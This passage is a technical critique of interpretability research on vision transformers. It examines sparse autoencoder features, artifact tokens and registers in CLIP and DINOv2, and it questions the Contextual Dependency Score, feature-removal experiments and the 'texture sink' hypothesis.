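An artifact that kept the same grid position in both crops would move one row and one column relative to the picture, a distance of 1.41 patches. The measured distances are at least three times as large, so artifacts must often move to different parts of the picture. The content of a patch therefore does not determine whether it becomes an artifact.

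The small number of artifacts may explain part of the gap. If attention falls on three artifacts and one of them moves, about a third of the total moves, while small changes among 200 ordinary tokens can largely cancel out. The DINOv2 result is also somewhat surprising because other researchers found no artifact tokens at the output of the Base model, though Ro and colleagues used its second-to-last layer.

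### Stable and unstable features

Most features in the three CLIP models had low scores, but the distributions had separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues split each dictionary's features at a score between the main peak and the higher ones. For CLIP Large that score was 0.20, equivalent to the activation moving 4.2 patches on average.

The unstable features, those above the dividing score, made up 15% of the dictionary in CLIP Large (4,881 of 32,768), 29% in CLIP Base (7,247 of 24,576) and 32% in the 336-pixel model (10,445 of 32,768). In CLIP Large, the unstable features had an average activation of 171.6 on artifact tokens and 2.7 on ordinary ones. The stable features averaged 25.4 on artifact tokens and 52.4 on ordinary ones.

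Ro and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a feature uses local information, but the score only measures whether the feature keeps firing in the same place. An Elsewhere feature covers most of the background in both crops, so its map would hardly move and its score would probably be low, even though the evidence for it would still be on the animal. "Despair" could also score low if it stayed on the same area of floor. A feature can score low and still depend on distant evidence, so the score can't replace an attribution or masking test.

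The score also depends on the choice of exemplars, because it uses only five images per feature. Ro and colleagues do not say how they combine patch activations to choose these images. Suppose a bird feature has an activation of 20 on birds and 40 on artifacts in a few pictures without birds. In CLIP Large, its map might move one patch in the bird pictures and six in the others. Ranking images by maximum patch activation could select five pictures with artifacts, giving a score of 6 / 21.2 = 0.28, where 21.2 is the diagonal of the patch grid, and the feature would count as unstable. Ranking by the mean could select five pictures of large birds, giving a score of 0.05, which would count as stable.

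### Removing each group

Ro and colleagues tested what each of the two groups contributes by subtracting that group's part of the autoencoder's reconstruction from the final patch vectors. They then trained new linear probes on what was left. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent, segmentation performance on ADE20k and depth error.

| Model | Features removed | Accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error |
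|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Base | None | 74.8 | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| CLIP Base | Unstable | 75.5 | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| CLIP Base | Stable | 64.9 | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP Large | None | 80.8 | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| CLIP Large | Unstable | 81.3 | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| CLIP Large | Stable | 78.3 | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| CLIP Large, 336-pixel | None | 80.7 | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| CLIP Large, 336-pixel | Unstable | 82.1 | 24.0 | 0.789 |
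| CLIP Large, 336-pixel | Stable | 82.9 | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Removing the stable features badly damaged segmentation in every model, but removing the unstable ones barely affected it. Base versions of DINOv2 and DeiT-III showed the same pattern, so the stable features matter for tasks that label individual patches.

The classification results were less consistent. Removing the stable features lowered accuracy in CLIP Base and CLIP Large but raised it by 2.2 points in the 336-pixel model, a larger gain than removing the unstable ones gave. Ro and colleagues suggest that unstable features become more useful for classification as models or images get larger. The division is also less clear in the 336-pixel model, where even the stable features were more active on artifact tokens (89.3) than on ordinary ones (50.9).

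The stable group is two to six times as large as the unstable group, so removing it may do more damage simply because it takes away more of the vector. Removing random groups of the same sizes would have shown how much of the difference is due to size. The depth probes also received the unaltered class token, which could have replaced image-wide information lost from the patches.

The experiment measures what a new classifier can extract from the final patch vectors, which CLIP's own output does not use.

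### Separating context from position

Shifting the crop changes both a patch's surroundings and its position embedding. Ro and colleagues acknowledge this, and their score combines the two changes.

Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, compared DINOv2's vector for a patch in a full 448-pixel image with its vector for the same pixels in a 280-pixel crop. Using 900 images from Pascal VOC, they tested whether the vectors changed more for background 4 to 16 pixels from an object than for background at least 64 pixels away. A ratio above 1 means that the vectors changed more near the object.

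| Model | Highest ratio in any layer | Ratio at the same image position, layer 5 | Ratio in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Small, registers | 1.57 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Base | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| Base, registers | 1.67 | 1.20 | 1.06 |

When Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same position in different images, objects appeared to affect the background around them only in the models with registers, mostly within 16 pixels of the object, or about one patch. Position matters because objects in this dataset tend to be near the centre of the picture, so background close to an object is also more central. The highest ratios, which don't account for this, suggest a strong effect in all four models.

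Some of what remains may come from object pixels inside the nearest patches. The comparison would also miss an Elsewhere feature that was equally active near the object and far from it, because losing the object would change near and far patches alike.

Kumar and Jain's result is a reason to control for position before treating a high Contextual Dependency Score as evidence that a feature depends on context, although they did not test the score and their crops removed far more of the picture than a one-patch shift does. One way to do this would be to keep every patch in place and replace only the pixels along the border.

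### Do artifact tokens carry texture?

The difference between where a feature fires and where the evidence for it lies also affects what researchers conclude about artifact tokens. Varma and colleagues propose that these tokens are a "texture sink", where DINOv2 stores texture and background structure so that they don't interfere with information about objects. They trained separate autoencoders on high-norm patch tokens and on registers from layer 8 of the Small model. To label each feature, they took the nine tokens where it was most active, cut out the corresponding image patches, and had the vision-language model Gemma 3 describe them.

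The captions for high-norm tokens mostly described texture and background, but this is weak evidence about what the tokens contain. Artifact tokens tend to sit on plain background, so the patches beneath them would show sky, grass or wall regardless of where the tokens' information came from. Similarly, the caption for the "despair" feature would have described a floor if Varma and colleagues had used this method on it.

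In the comparison with registers, Varma and colleagues found that register features were more often about objects and other high-level concepts. But a register has no patch to cut out, and they do not explain which images Gemma 3 was given for these features. If it was given whole pictures, its captions would mention objects more often than captions of tiny background patches would. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features in the Base model that were active only on registers, and these mostly concerned lighting, motion blur, lens effects and style, not objects.

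Varma and colleagues also projected the activations into CLIP's space and compared them with words, which again linked the high-norm tokens to texture and background. This check avoids Gemma 3's possible biases, but its independence depends on how they learned the projection, which they do not describe. If they learned it from pairs of tokens and the patches beneath them, the check would repeat the original problem.

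Probe results from larger models contradict the texture hypothesis. Darcet and colleagues' probes identified car models far better from one artifact token than from one ordinary patch token, which background texture could not explain. Ma and colleagues trace image-wide information in the artifacts of DINOv2 Large to the class token. This also conflicts with the idea that these artifacts store local texture. The high-norm tokens in the Small model may be different, because that model appears to have no true artifacts.

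Varma and colleagues also tested whether the features matter to the model. They set the five most active features on the chosen tokens to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the network. They then did the same with the five least active. The table shows the drop in cosine similarity between the patch representations before and after the change.

| Autoencoder trained on | Five most active removed (%) | Five least active removed (%) |
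|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17 | 47.05 |
| High-norm patches | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86 | 7.39 |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as high-norm features for keeping the representation stable. But removing the least active register features did almost as much damage as removing the most active ones, so the experiment does not show that the content of particular features matters.

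One reason may be that the two sets of features overlap. The autoencoders allow only six active features per token, so if both sets include only active features, they share at least four. Another possible reason is that decoding replaces the whole token. For the autoencoders trained on registers or high-norm patches, the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original was only about 0.63 before any features were removed. Putting back a reconstruction with no features removed would have shown how much damage the replacement does on its own.

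Varma and colleagues recognise that the meaning of the removed features does not explain the damage. In a further test, replacing one register with an average had almost no effect, but replacing a second reduced the similarity by about 0.50. They infer that the registers can absorb only limited disturbance. Beyond that limit, the same five features became the most active whatever the image showed, which suggests a general breakdown rather than the loss of a particular concept.

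The result of this further test is hard to reconcile with Parodi and colleagues' finding that a model of the same size works almost as well when its registers are set to average values. The two studies may have calculated the averages differently. Parodi and colleagues averaged over many images, which gives each register a fairly typical value. Averaging over the four registers could instead give each one a value it never normally has.

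A more direct test of the texture hypothesis would change the object elsewhere in the image while keeping the patch under a high-norm token the same. If the feature encodes the patch's texture, its activation should stay roughly the same. If replacing a car with a dog changed the activation substantially, the caption of the background patch would be the wrong label for the feature.
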